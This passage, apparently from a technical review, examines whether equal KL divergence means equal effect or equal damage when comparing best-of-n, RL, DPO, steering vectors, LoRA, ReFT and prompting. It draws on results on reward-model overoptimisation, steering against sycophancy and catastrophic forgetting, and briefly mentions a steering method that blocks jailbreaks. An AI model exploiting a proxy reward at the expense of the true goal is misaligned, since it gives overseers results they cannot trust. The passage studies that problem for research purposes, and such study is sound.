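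Another possible weakness is the best-of-n formula itself. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can overstate the true KL, by an amount that can grow without limit as n increases. Correcting this would put best-of-n's KL even further below RL's, so the overstatement cannot explain why RL used more KL.

### Frontiers in later work

Researchers still compare methods by KL despite this warning. They usually vary the strength of each method, plot reward against KL and join the points into a curve, called a frontier. A method whose curve lies above another's achieves more reward at every KL.

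Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, used such curves to compare decoding-time edits with trained models. Their method trains a small scorer to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. They used its scores either to adjust the probability of each next token or to choose the best of several continuations, one block of text at a time. They compared both versions with best-of-n, PPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO). DPO and IPO learn from pairs of better and worse responses.

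The first experiment rewarded longer answers, so the proxy and gold rewards were identical. Best-of-n gave longer answers than PPO at equal KL. Blockwise selection matched best-of-n with far fewer samples, as 6 continuations per block gave about the same length and KL as choosing among 50 complete responses. Adjusting each token also beat all three trained methods. However, a frontier ranks methods only for the reward it plots, and the results changed when the aim was helpful and harmless answers. Adjusting each token then offered little improvement over the trained methods, and best-of-n beat every other method.

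Mudgal and colleagues estimated KL from samples for the trained models but used upper bounds for the methods that select among responses. For blockwise selection, the bound is the best-of-n formula multiplied by the number of blocks. With 6 continuations, that is 0.96 nats per block, so ten blocks nearly reach the 10-nat limit of their comparisons. Because the bounds can overstate the selection methods' KL, those methods' lead is more convincing.

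The experiment in which Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection to a DPO model is harder to interpret. They gave the total KL as about 5 nats, 2.5 from DPO and 2.5 from selection, but KLs from successive changes do not generally add up. If both changes shift a normal reward distribution in the same direction, the shifts add and KL grows with the square of the total shift, so two steps of 2.5 nats end up 10 nats from the base model. The combined method had the best frontier by a narrow margin, and measuring the KL directly could remove its lead.

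Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, treat KL as a budget that allows comparison "in a calibrated way". They trained models with the same IPO loss on either a fixed set of responses (offline) or responses that the model generated during training (online). A separate gold preference model then judged the results against a fixed baseline. On four datasets, online training generally won more often at equal KL and reached a higher peak win rate. Better tuning is unlikely to explain the advantage, since they used one set of training settings for the online method but pooled the results of many for the offline one.

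In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC, none of which trains a separate reward model. They used seven values of β and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and asked GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with ones people had written. Win rates generally rose and then fell as KL increased. Under looser penalties, the largest models often did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL kept rising. At the same β, the smallest model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones, and IPO generally reached a lower KL than DPO or SLiC.

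Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in the square root of KL, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The win rates rise and then fall, but the data don't show which of the two formulas applies, so the good fit is weaker support for a common law than it may seem.

Frontiers can also show where in a response KL divergence is worthwhile. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) drew the first tokens of each response from a DPO model and the rest from its reference model. This gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than using the DPO model throughout. Much of the divergence in the later tokens must therefore have added little reward.

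### How preference data limits the useful budget

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave better results, but they could not find a simple law for the improvement. Aouad and colleagues proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and only a fraction f of the responses suit any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so on average at most 2fM of the responses in the data suit the prompt. Nothing is known about the other suitable responses, so they are on average no better than a random choice. At best, one can find the best of the known ones, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws gives a second ceiling, σ√(2 ln(1 + 2fM)).

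The lower of the two ceilings applies. If 1 per cent of responses suit a prompt, 600 comparisons limit the gain to 2.3σ, equivalent to a KL budget of 2.6 nats, and 300,000 limit it to 4.2σ, equivalent to 8.7 nats. KL above these budgets cannot improve the best achievable gain, and each doubling of the data adds only about 0.7 nats to the useful budget.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. To optimise the choice among these responses, they used best-of-n, with n up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats), and exponential tilting, which they approximated by weighting each response by exp(proxy reward/β). For every proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that each method reached at any strength.

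The peak rose with the square root of ln M for both methods. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance with best-of-n and 99.1 per cent with tilting. It still explained about 95 per cent when noise changed a third of the labels. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less well between √ln M and ln M, which explained 99.0 per cent of the variance in the first case and did slightly better than √ln M for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

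These experiments test how the peak depends on data, but not how reward depends on KL below the peak. The evidence for that relationship is the mathematical ceiling and Gao and colleagues' curves. The law fit closely even though the rewards were not exactly normal, which suggests that it does not depend strongly on the assumption of normality.

### How both findings can stand

Gao and colleagues found that two methods used KL very differently, while Aouad and colleagues found that two methods followed the same law. The results are compatible because the first study involved training the model's weights, while the second involved only selecting or reweighting existing responses.

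By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two models' response distributions is the sum of two terms. The first measures the change in how often each reward level occurs, and the second measures the change in which responses occur at a given reward level. Only the first change can raise the average reward.

Best-of-n and exponential tilting change a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the same relative probabilities, and none of the KL divergence comes from shifts between them. RL changes weights that affect every response, and it can alter length, tone or vocabulary even where they don't affect the reward.

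To illustrate Gao and colleagues' first reason with numbers, suppose that an RL run achieves the same gain as best-of-64, 2.34σ, with the smallest possible KL divergence, 2.75 nats. Suppose it also lengthens responses by two standard deviations. If length is normally distributed and independent of the reward, this adds 2²/2 = 2 nats. The run's total is then 4.75 nats, compared with 3.17 for best-of-64, so it looks 50 per cent stronger by KL even though it produced the same gain.

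Aouad and colleagues' two methods, by contrast, are nearly the same. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that any method with nearly the same reward as exponential tilting, and no more KL, must produce nearly the same distribution of responses. The KL between the two distributions is at most the difference in reward divided by β. For normal rewards, best-of-64 earns 0.18σ less reward than tilting at equal KL, which corresponds to a KL of 0.44 nats between the two distributions.

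Yang and colleagues also proved that the difference becomes negligible for long responses, under the simplifying assumptions that the model draws each token independently of the ones before it and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for each token. In their example, with a three-token vocabulary and ten-token responses, choosing the best of about three responses came very close to the optimum. Real language models don't draw tokens independently, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) covers the case in which each token depends on earlier ones.

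We therefore can't infer much about methods that train weights from the agreement between best-of-n and tilting. Exponential tilting is the ideal solution of RL with a KL penalty, but a real training run may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall in an experiment where they knew the reward function exactly. They estimated the optimum by reweighting many samples from the base model, and compared it with PPO at the same KL. After 2 million training continuations, PPO's reward was well below the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap. So PPO policies trained from the same base model on the same reward function earned different rewards at the same KL, depending on how long they were trained.

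This also explains how best-of-n can beat methods that directly optimise reward against KL. No method can beat the exact solution to that optimisation problem, but PPO, DPO and IPO only approximate it, and best-of-n often comes closer.

A KL axis is therefore suitable for comparing efficiency. Tang and colleagues report that online training gained more at the same KL, and this conclusion does not assume that the two methods did equal amounts of optimisation. However, the same plot does not show which method did more optimisation, and a KL budget that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

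The stronger version of premise 3, that equal KL means equal effect, is therefore false. The weaker version, that equal KL means equal damage, is false for at least one kind of damage, because best-of-n and RL begin to overoptimise at different KLs. These experiments did not test whether equal KL causes equal loss of unrelated abilities.

The ceiling also makes it possible to judge a steering vector or a prompt without comparing it to another method. The steering vector in the earlier example uses 10 nats per response. If rewards are normally distributed, an ideal method could raise the average reward by 4.5σ with that much KL. If the vector raises it by 1σ, an ideal method could have done the same with 0.5 nats, a twentieth as much.

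## Steering and fine-tuning compared at equal KL

Steering vectors and fine-tuned models, like best-of-n sampling and RL, improve responses by different amounts at equal KL. In experiments that hold KL fixed, some interventions have a large effect on behaviour, some have none, and some have the opposite of the intended effect. A short derivation for small changes shows what a KL budget does and does not determine.

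### The effect of a small push

Let s be a behaviour score, such as the log-odds that a model prefers a true answer to a false one. Its gradient ∇s is the direction in which the activations have to move for s to rise fastest. A small push with coefficient c along a direction v changes s by about c · vᵀ∇s and, by the Fisher approximation, has a KL of κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv. Solving the second expression for c and substituting it into the first gives the formula that Luo and colleagues use:

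Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

The factor √(2κ) depends only on the budget, and the fraction depends only on the direction. The fraction's numerator measures how far the direction points towards the behaviour, and its denominator measures how strongly the direction changes outputs of any kind. Two interventions with equal KL therefore move the outputs equally far, but they can differ in how much of that movement is towards the behaviour.

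The fraction is easier to interpret when s is the average of some reward over the next token. It then equals σr, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model and r is the correlation, across tokens, between the reward and the shift in the logits. If r is 1, the effect is σ√(2κ), the upper bound from the RLHF literature. If r is 0, the intervention uses the whole KL budget on changes that don't affect the score.

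In the soup example, suppose the reward is 1 for "saucepan" and 0 otherwise, so that σ is 0.4, and that each of three edits has a KL of 0.005 nats, the full budget. Raising the logit of "saucepan" has a correlation of 1 with the reward and adds about 4 percentage points to the probability of "saucepan". Raising the logit of "ladle" instead has a correlation of −0.17 and lowers that probability by 0.7 points, and raising the logit of "pot" has a correlation of −0.76 and lowers it by 3.1 points.

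The ceiling applies only if the KL and the score come from the same text. Steering studies often measure KL on neutral prompts and behaviour on target prompts, and a vector that barely affects the neutral prompts can still have a large effect on the target prompts. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) uses this deliberately. Its method, KL-then-steer, trains a model so that adding a steering vector causes little KL divergence from the original model on ordinary requests, then steers the trained model towards refusing harmful requests. The best version prevented 44 per cent of the jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) that worked on the original Llama 2 model, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell by only about 1.5 per cent. The paper also tested cautious system prompts and LoRA, but did not match the methods by KL.

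### Why matching vector length does not do even this

Vectors of equal length can differ greatly in vᵀFv, and the formula shows that this can reverse a ranking. Take the earlier pair, with values of 0.2 and 0.002, and suppose that the sensitive vector changes the score by 1 per unit of coefficient and the insensitive one by 0.5:

| | Sensitive vector | Insensitive vector |
|---|---|---|
| KL at a coefficient of 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
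| Score change at a coefficient of 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient needed for 0.1 nats | 1 | 10 |
| Score change at 0.1 nats | 1 | 5 |

When the two vectors have equal length, the sensitive one looks twice as effective but produces a hundred times as much KL. The insensitive vector has five times the effect once their KL is matched.

For a vector v added just before the output layer, Entesari and colleagues prove that the vector's length limits how large the KL can be: KL ≤ ½σ²‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of v and σ is the largest factor by which the output layer can stretch any vector. There is no matching lower limit, because even a very long vector has no effect if it raises every logit equally.

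Steering vectors that are the same fraction of the activation's length can still produce very different KL in different models. When Sadeghi and Becker added vectors a tenth as long as the activation, the KL on neutral sentences was about 0.001 to 0.002 nats in a LLaMA and a Qwen model. It was about a hundred times as large in a Gemma model, so they used vectors a hundredth as long as the activation there.

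### 960 directions at 0.1 nats

Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less ready to agree with a user who is wrong). They built it from the average difference in activations between paired examples. They measured behaviour by the gap in logits between two possible answers to each of 128 questions, and the vector raised this gap by 4.23 on average.

They compared it with 960 other directions, each scaled to produce a KL divergence of between 0.09 and 0.11 nats on neutral prompts. A third were completely random. Another third were random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. For the rest, they rebuilt the original vector after randomly choosing whether to flip the sign of each pair's difference, which should cancel out the concept. In the table, a cosine of 1 means that a direction is the same as the original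 vector's, 0 that it is perpendicular and −1 that it is opposite.

| Type of direction | Score change exceeded by the top 5% | Directions that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The completely random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect of 4.23. The exact negation of the real vector lowered it by 3.90. The effects of interventions with the same KL therefore ranged from −3.90 to 4.23.

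The experiment also shows where the formula fails. According to the formula, a direction and its negation have opposite effects, so random directions should average zero. Their average of 1.12 means almost any disturbance of this size tends to raise this score. The tendency is weak for the real vector, since 4.23 and −3.90 average only 0.17. A random direction may need a much larger coefficient to reach 0.1 nats, which would take it further outside the range where the formula holds.

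The effect also rises less than proportionally with alignment. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 directions by their cosine with the real vector:

| Average cosine with the real vector | Effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.30 has nearly three quarters of the full effect. The grouping mixes three types of direction that also differ in other ways, so Luo and colleagues call it descriptive. They found similar saturation when they built directions with a known alignment to the gradient of the score. A tenfold increase in alignment, from 0.02 to 0.20, raised the effect 2.5-fold, from 1.70 to 4.27. At 0.1 nats, direction determines the sign of the effect, but the formula predicts its size poorly.

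Luo and colleagues conclude that matched KL "fixes an operating point rather than a dose". It provides a common setting at which to compare directions, but one can't predict the effect of doubling the KL, because the effect per square root of KL is uneven. A ranking at 0.1 nats may not hold at 0.01 or 1.

The same budget also had very different effects in different models. A vector for continuing English text in French changed its score by 12.5 in Qwen3-14B and by 1.23 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Differences in the scale of the models' logits may explain part of this gap, but they cannot explain why vectors built from a set of fact-checking claims moved the score by 0.37 in the intended direction in Qwen3-14B and by 0.13 in the wrong direction in Gemma-3-27B.

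Even within one model, a higher score does not necessarily mean better answers. Luo and colleagues also tested two models on factual questions where the user stated either a correct or an incorrect answer, and scored each model in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three, it also lowered that score when the user was right, so the vector may have made the model more likely to disagree with the user rather than more accurate. Human raters then judged the models' written replies to users who were wrong. Steering raised the share of correct replies by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but by less than 2 in Qwen3-14B, although only the Qwen vector had passed the earlier test on fact-checking scores.

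These results cover only one way of building vectors, and the comparison of 960 directions covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Researchers often train a probe, a direction that detects whether a concept is present in the activations, and then reuse it as a steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker asked whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for steering at a fixed KL.

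The experiment used a series of 14 directions for each concept. The series starts with the mean difference between activations with and without the concept, which is the usual steering vector. Later directions put less and less weight on dimensions in which examples of the same class differ widely, which makes the two classes easier to tell apart. The three models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the main concepts were truthfulness and positive sentiment. The KL budget was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, depending on the model and concept, and covered only the next token after each of 200 neutral sentences.

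In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. The best detectors ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. But the best detectors had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect at the same KL when used as steering vectors for truthfulness.

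For sentiment, the best detectors steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had 27 to 56 per cent more effect. When the probe and the steering vector used the same prompts, this advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen.

A simplified version of the formula explains much of the result. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that a push affects the behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. The detecting directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and their coefficients could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the mean difference's within the same budget. Multiplying the cosine by the relative coefficient predicts a third to two thirds of the mean difference's effect. Across the 14 directions, predictions and measurements had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but some individual predictions were inaccurate.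 For truthfulness in Gemma, for example, the predicted effect was 0.33 of the mean difference's and the measured effect was 0.64. The formula accounts for behaviour better here than in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where the budget was at least 35 times as large.

The ranking was also fairly stable across small budgets. When Sadeghi and Becker reread their curves at KL budgets from one quarter to four times the original, the best steering direction was never the best detector of truthfulness, and it stayed closer to the mean difference.

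They also compared a useful vector with a random one in an experiment on trivia questions. Steering towards "I don't know" made the models abstain on more of the questions they had previously got wrong. For errors the models had not repeated consistently, abstention rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for a random vector with the same KL on neutral text. For errors the models had repeated in at least four of five samples, the useful vector raised abstention by only 2 to 5 points. The same vector at the same KL can therefore have very different effects on different questions.

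### Steering, ReFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning in games

The comparisons so far are between one steering vector and another. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) compares steering with three kinds of fine-tuning at equal KL, but in small networks that play games. These networks choose moves instead of tokens, so the KL is between two distributions over moves.

Their method finds a steering vector by recording the network's moves, computing how the activations would have to change to make each move more likely, and averaging these changes, with more weight on moves that led to a higher reward. They compared it with LoRA, full fine-tuning and ReFT, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a small adjustment to the activations. They set each method's strength using the Fisher approximation, c = √(2κ/vᵀFv), with a target KL of 0.1 nats, and then measured the KL on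 new data.

The simplest game is a gridworld, a small board on which the network has to reach a goal by an upper or a lower route. Without intervention, it took the upper route 43 per cent of the time. The aim was to make it prefer that route. The table gives means and standard deviations over repeated fits:

| Method | Numbers stored | Probability of the upper route | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|
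| Steering vector | 32 | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.097 ± 0.004 |
| ReFT | 66 | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.097 ± 0.006 |
| LoRA | 76 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.138 ± 0.097 |
| Full fine-tuning | 484 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.091 ± 0.002 |

Full fine-tuning had the largest effect with the least KL, but the differences are small compared with the variation between fits. LoRA overshot the KL target because, in one fit, the network hardly responded to a tiny push along the direction that LoRA had learned. This made vᵀFv close to zero, so the formula gave a coefficient that was far too large. LoRA's row is therefore not a matched comparison, although the extra KL did not give it a larger effect. Choosing the coefficient by searching on measured KL would avoid the problem, and Poupart and colleagues suggest such a correction for future work.

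They repeated the comparison in chess with Maia, a family of networks trained to play like people of a given rating. They fitted each method separately to three kinds of tactical puzzle, again at 0.1 nats. The gain is the average rise in the natural logarithm of the correct move's probability:

| Method | Maia-1100 | Maia-1500 | Maia-1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.425 | 0.403 | 0.418 |
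| ReFT | 0.449 | 0.378 | 0.428 |
| LoRA | 0.445 | 0.378 | 0.414 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.444 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

A gain of 0.4 means the correct move is about 1.5 times as probable. The methods are within 7 per cent of each other in every column. The steering vector comes first with Maia-1500 and last with Maia-1100, so Poupart and colleagues do not claim a general ranking.

The place of the intervention mattered far more than the method. These are the gains for Maia-1500 when each method could change only one part of the network, still at 0.1 nats:

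| Part of the network | Steering vector | ReFT | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.417 | 0.398 | 0.343 | 0.351 |
| Last block | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.194 | 0.233 |
| Output head | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.182 | 0.187 |

Moving the steering vector from the first block to the output head cut its gain by more than three quarters. It also reversed the ranking, with steering having the largest gain in the first block and the smallest in the output head. A comparison of steering and fine-tuning at equal KL therefore also depends on which layer each one modifies.

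Each of Poupart and colleagues' adaptations for the three kinds of puzzle produced a KL of about 0.1 nats alone, but applying all three at once produced 0.66 to 0.69 nats, depending on the method. Under the square law, three adaptations of this size would total 0.3 nats if they changed the outputs in unrelated ways and 0.9 nats if they were identical. The adaptations must therefore overlap considerably, and matching their KL individually does not guarantee a match when they are combined.

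Their football experiment gave much less similar results. The aim was to make a simulated team pass more. All methods had a measured KL between 0.10 and 0.12 nats, but completed passes per match varied widely:

| Method | Completed passes |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 6.0 |
| Random vector | 5.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.8 |
| ReFT | 16.0 |
| Steering vector | 29.8 |
| LoRA | 32.0 |

The number of passes varied greatly from match to match, with standard deviations of up to 18, so the order of the top two is unreliable. But full fine-tuning, which had done best in the gridworld, had no more effect here than a random vector.

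These experiments show that such a comparison is feasible, but they provide little evidence about which method is most efficient in a language model. Even the largest network tested is tiny compared with a language model. The chess test scores single moves in fixed positions, so an early choice cannot change later ones as it does in generated text. None of the networks takes instructions as input, so the experiments could not test prompting.

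### What AxBench can and cannot show

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a well-known benchmark, includes prompting but does not compare methods at equal KL. It tested how well different methods can bring a given concept into a model's answers, using 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

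For each concept and steering method, they tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions, kept the one with the highest overall score and tested it on the other half. Prompts and fine-tuned models had no adjustable strength. These are some of the average scores:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (a low-rank form of ReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
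| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Prompting ranked first overall, mainly because of its lead on the larger model. On the smaller model, it was level with LoReFT. Full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 of the concepts.

The ranking shows which method produced the best answers by these criteria, which is usually what someone choosing a method wants to know, but not how much each method changed the model. Suppose the prompt had a KL of 0.4 nats per token and a steering vector had 0.05. If they were equally efficient, the square-root rule would give the prompt 2.8 times the effect, so its higher score alone would not show that it was more efficient.

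The choice of strengths provides some indirect evidence. Wu and colleagues could have used more KL for the steering vectors, but the strengths they chose received better ratings from the judge. Ratings for relevance to the instruction fell steadily as the strength increased. Going beyond the chosen strength must therefore have lowered the ratings for relevance or fluency at least as much as it raised those for the concept. This suggests that the vectors' additional KL was poorly directed, but it doesn't show how they would compare with prompts at a small budget. The benchmark also measures side effects only in answers where the concept is wanted, so it doesn't test whether a method disturbs answers to unrelated questions.

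More recent studies qualify the ranking, though they don't match KL. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting was best overall. Steering could match or beat it when the target was broad, but fell further behind as the target became more specific. *Steer Like the LLM* trained steering methods to imitate the effect of a prompt, using a steering strength that varied by token. These methods compared well with prompting on Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but prompting remained better on a test with more complex instructions.

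### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared prompting, a steering vector and fine-tuning on the same language model at equal KL. Some come close. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering with LoRA and ReFT on 11 tasks, but chooses the steering strength by task score. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compares prompting, steering and small trained add-ons using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL, but measures how far each edited model's answers are from a desired set of answers rather than from the base model.

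The choice of prompts on which to match KL could determine the winner of the missing comparison. In the earlier example, an instruction to mention the Golden Gate Bridge had a KL of 0.4 nats on questions about San Francisco and 0.001 on others, while a steering vector had 0.05 on both. Matching on unrelated questions would mean weakening the vector to 0.001 nats, which by the square-root rule cuts its effect to about a seventh. Matching on San Francisco questions would mean strengthening it to 0.4 nats, which nearly triples its effect. The vector's effect would therefore be 20 times as large under the second match as under the first, although the rule is unreliable over so wide a range.

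## Whether KL predicts the loss of other abilities

The weaker form of premise 3 is that interventions with equal KL do equal damage to a model's other abilities. This could be true even though they can differ in how well they produce the wanted behaviour. The best-studied kind of damage is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task gets worse at things it could already do. KL predicted forgetting almost perfectly in a small image network and fairly well in one set of language-model experiments, but later studies found a weaker relationship. All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning.

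### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching new tasks to Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model. The tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on correct answers from another source, such as a stronger model. RL rewarded the model for correct answers it wrote itself, without a KL penalty.

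They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on these benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning caused much larger losses for the same improvement, especially when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks.

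They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was KL(base‖edited) on prompts from the new task, which requires no data from the old tasks. For the language models, a quadratic curve in KL explained 71 per cent of the variance in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates, because the errors of the fit average zero. But the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so a second cause of forgetting could also explain some of the remaining variance.

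For a cleaner test, Shenfeld and colleagues built ParityMNIST, a toy task for a small image network. They first trained the network to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. For the parity task, the network answered by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

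Many different answers are correct in this task, so equally accurate networks can be far apart. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the base network gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. Three ways of always being right have very different KLs:

| Edited network's answer | KL(edited‖base) |
|---|---|
| Always "0" | 1.71 |
| "0" or "4", equally often | 1.02 |
| Any even digit, equally often | 0.11 |

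Shenfeld and colleagues trained networks on labels of all three kinds. The last is the minimum-KL solution, which drops the wrong answers and rescales the rest, as top-p sampling does with unlikely tokens. (The table uses KL(edited‖base) because KL(base‖edited) is infinite for a network that never errs. Trained networks always leave wrong answers some probability.)

Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve as a function of KL for both supervised training and RL, with an R² of 0.96. The first two kinds of label gave different trade-offs between the new and old tasks, but their forgetting fell on the same curve. Training on the minimum-KL labels caused less forgetting than RL. This is the strongest evidence for the law, because the experimenters lowered the KL by changing only the labels, and forgetting fell as predicted. They could not repeat this test on the language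 models, because the minimum-KL answers are harder to calculate for them.

Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well in the toy task:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖edited) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(edited‖base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (the largest gap in the probability of any event) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information on the old task | 0.58 |
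| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

### Mixed replications

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training. One supervised method used answers from a larger model, and the other used the model's own correct answers. For two small models they also estimated KL(base‖edited) from 100 examples of the new task. Each cell gives the drop in percentage points, followed by the KL:

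| Model and method | Instructions | Knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, own answers | 6.9 / 52.4 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 25.3 / 796.7 |
| Llama 1B, larger model's answers | 26.2 / 61.1 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 |
| Llama 1B, RL | 1.6 / 2.6 | 0.3 / 4.1 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, own answers | 3.0 / 25.0 | 14.0 / 3.0 | 19.5 / 896.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, larger model's answers | 6.2 / 47.8 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 29.5 / 846.6 |
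| Qwen 1.5B, RL | 0.6 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting across all 18 pairs is 0.52. RL always had the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the higher KL caused less forgetting in four of six cases.

Pooling the tasks also weakens the correlation between KL and forgetting. Within a single task, the correlation is between 0.75 and 0.90, mostly because of the gap between RL and supervised training. For the same model and method, KL was at least 15 times as high on arithmetic as on the other tasks, perhaps because the figures are totals over longer answers, but forgetting did not rise in proportion. The Llama model lost nothing after RL on arithmetic with a KL of 70.6, while the Qwen model lost 14 points after training on its own answers to knowledge questions with a KL of 3.0. A KL budget from one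 task is therefore a poor guide to how much forgetting to expect on another.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught models new facts from documents. One collection consisted of invented news that contradicted what the models knew, and the other of biomedical texts. They correlated the average KL per token on the training documents with the loss of two other abilities:

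| Model and documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means that models with more KL forgot less. But each correlation is based on only six models, so it would have to be above 0.81 or below -0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. None is, so these results neither confirm nor refute the law. Padmanabhan and colleagues also warn about the small sample.

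A more serious problem is that, in their benchmark scores, a model with a single KL value lost much more of some abilities than others. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news, the Qwen model lost 25.4 points in mathematics and 14.9 in instruction following, but only 1.4 on a broad set of reasoning tasks, and it gained 0.9 on another reasoning test. The largest losses were in abilities that the model had acquired late in its original training, after it had learned to predict general text. At best, then, KL on the new task can predict average forgetting over a set of benchmarks, and that average depends on which benchmarks the experimenter includes.

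The law may also hold for one training method and not another. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) studied a method that makes random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. KL rose as performance on an old task fell. With GRPO, a common RL algorithm, KL and old-task accuracy showed no association. The GRPO models had drifted several orders of magnitude less, so they may have forgotten too little for a relationship to show. Some researchers already rely on the law. *GFT* (2026), for example, uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting, although it also reports benchmark scores.

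### When the law should hold

A proven limit on forgetting exists, but it uses KL on different prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, show that

change in average score on the old task ≤ B · √(H · k / 2)

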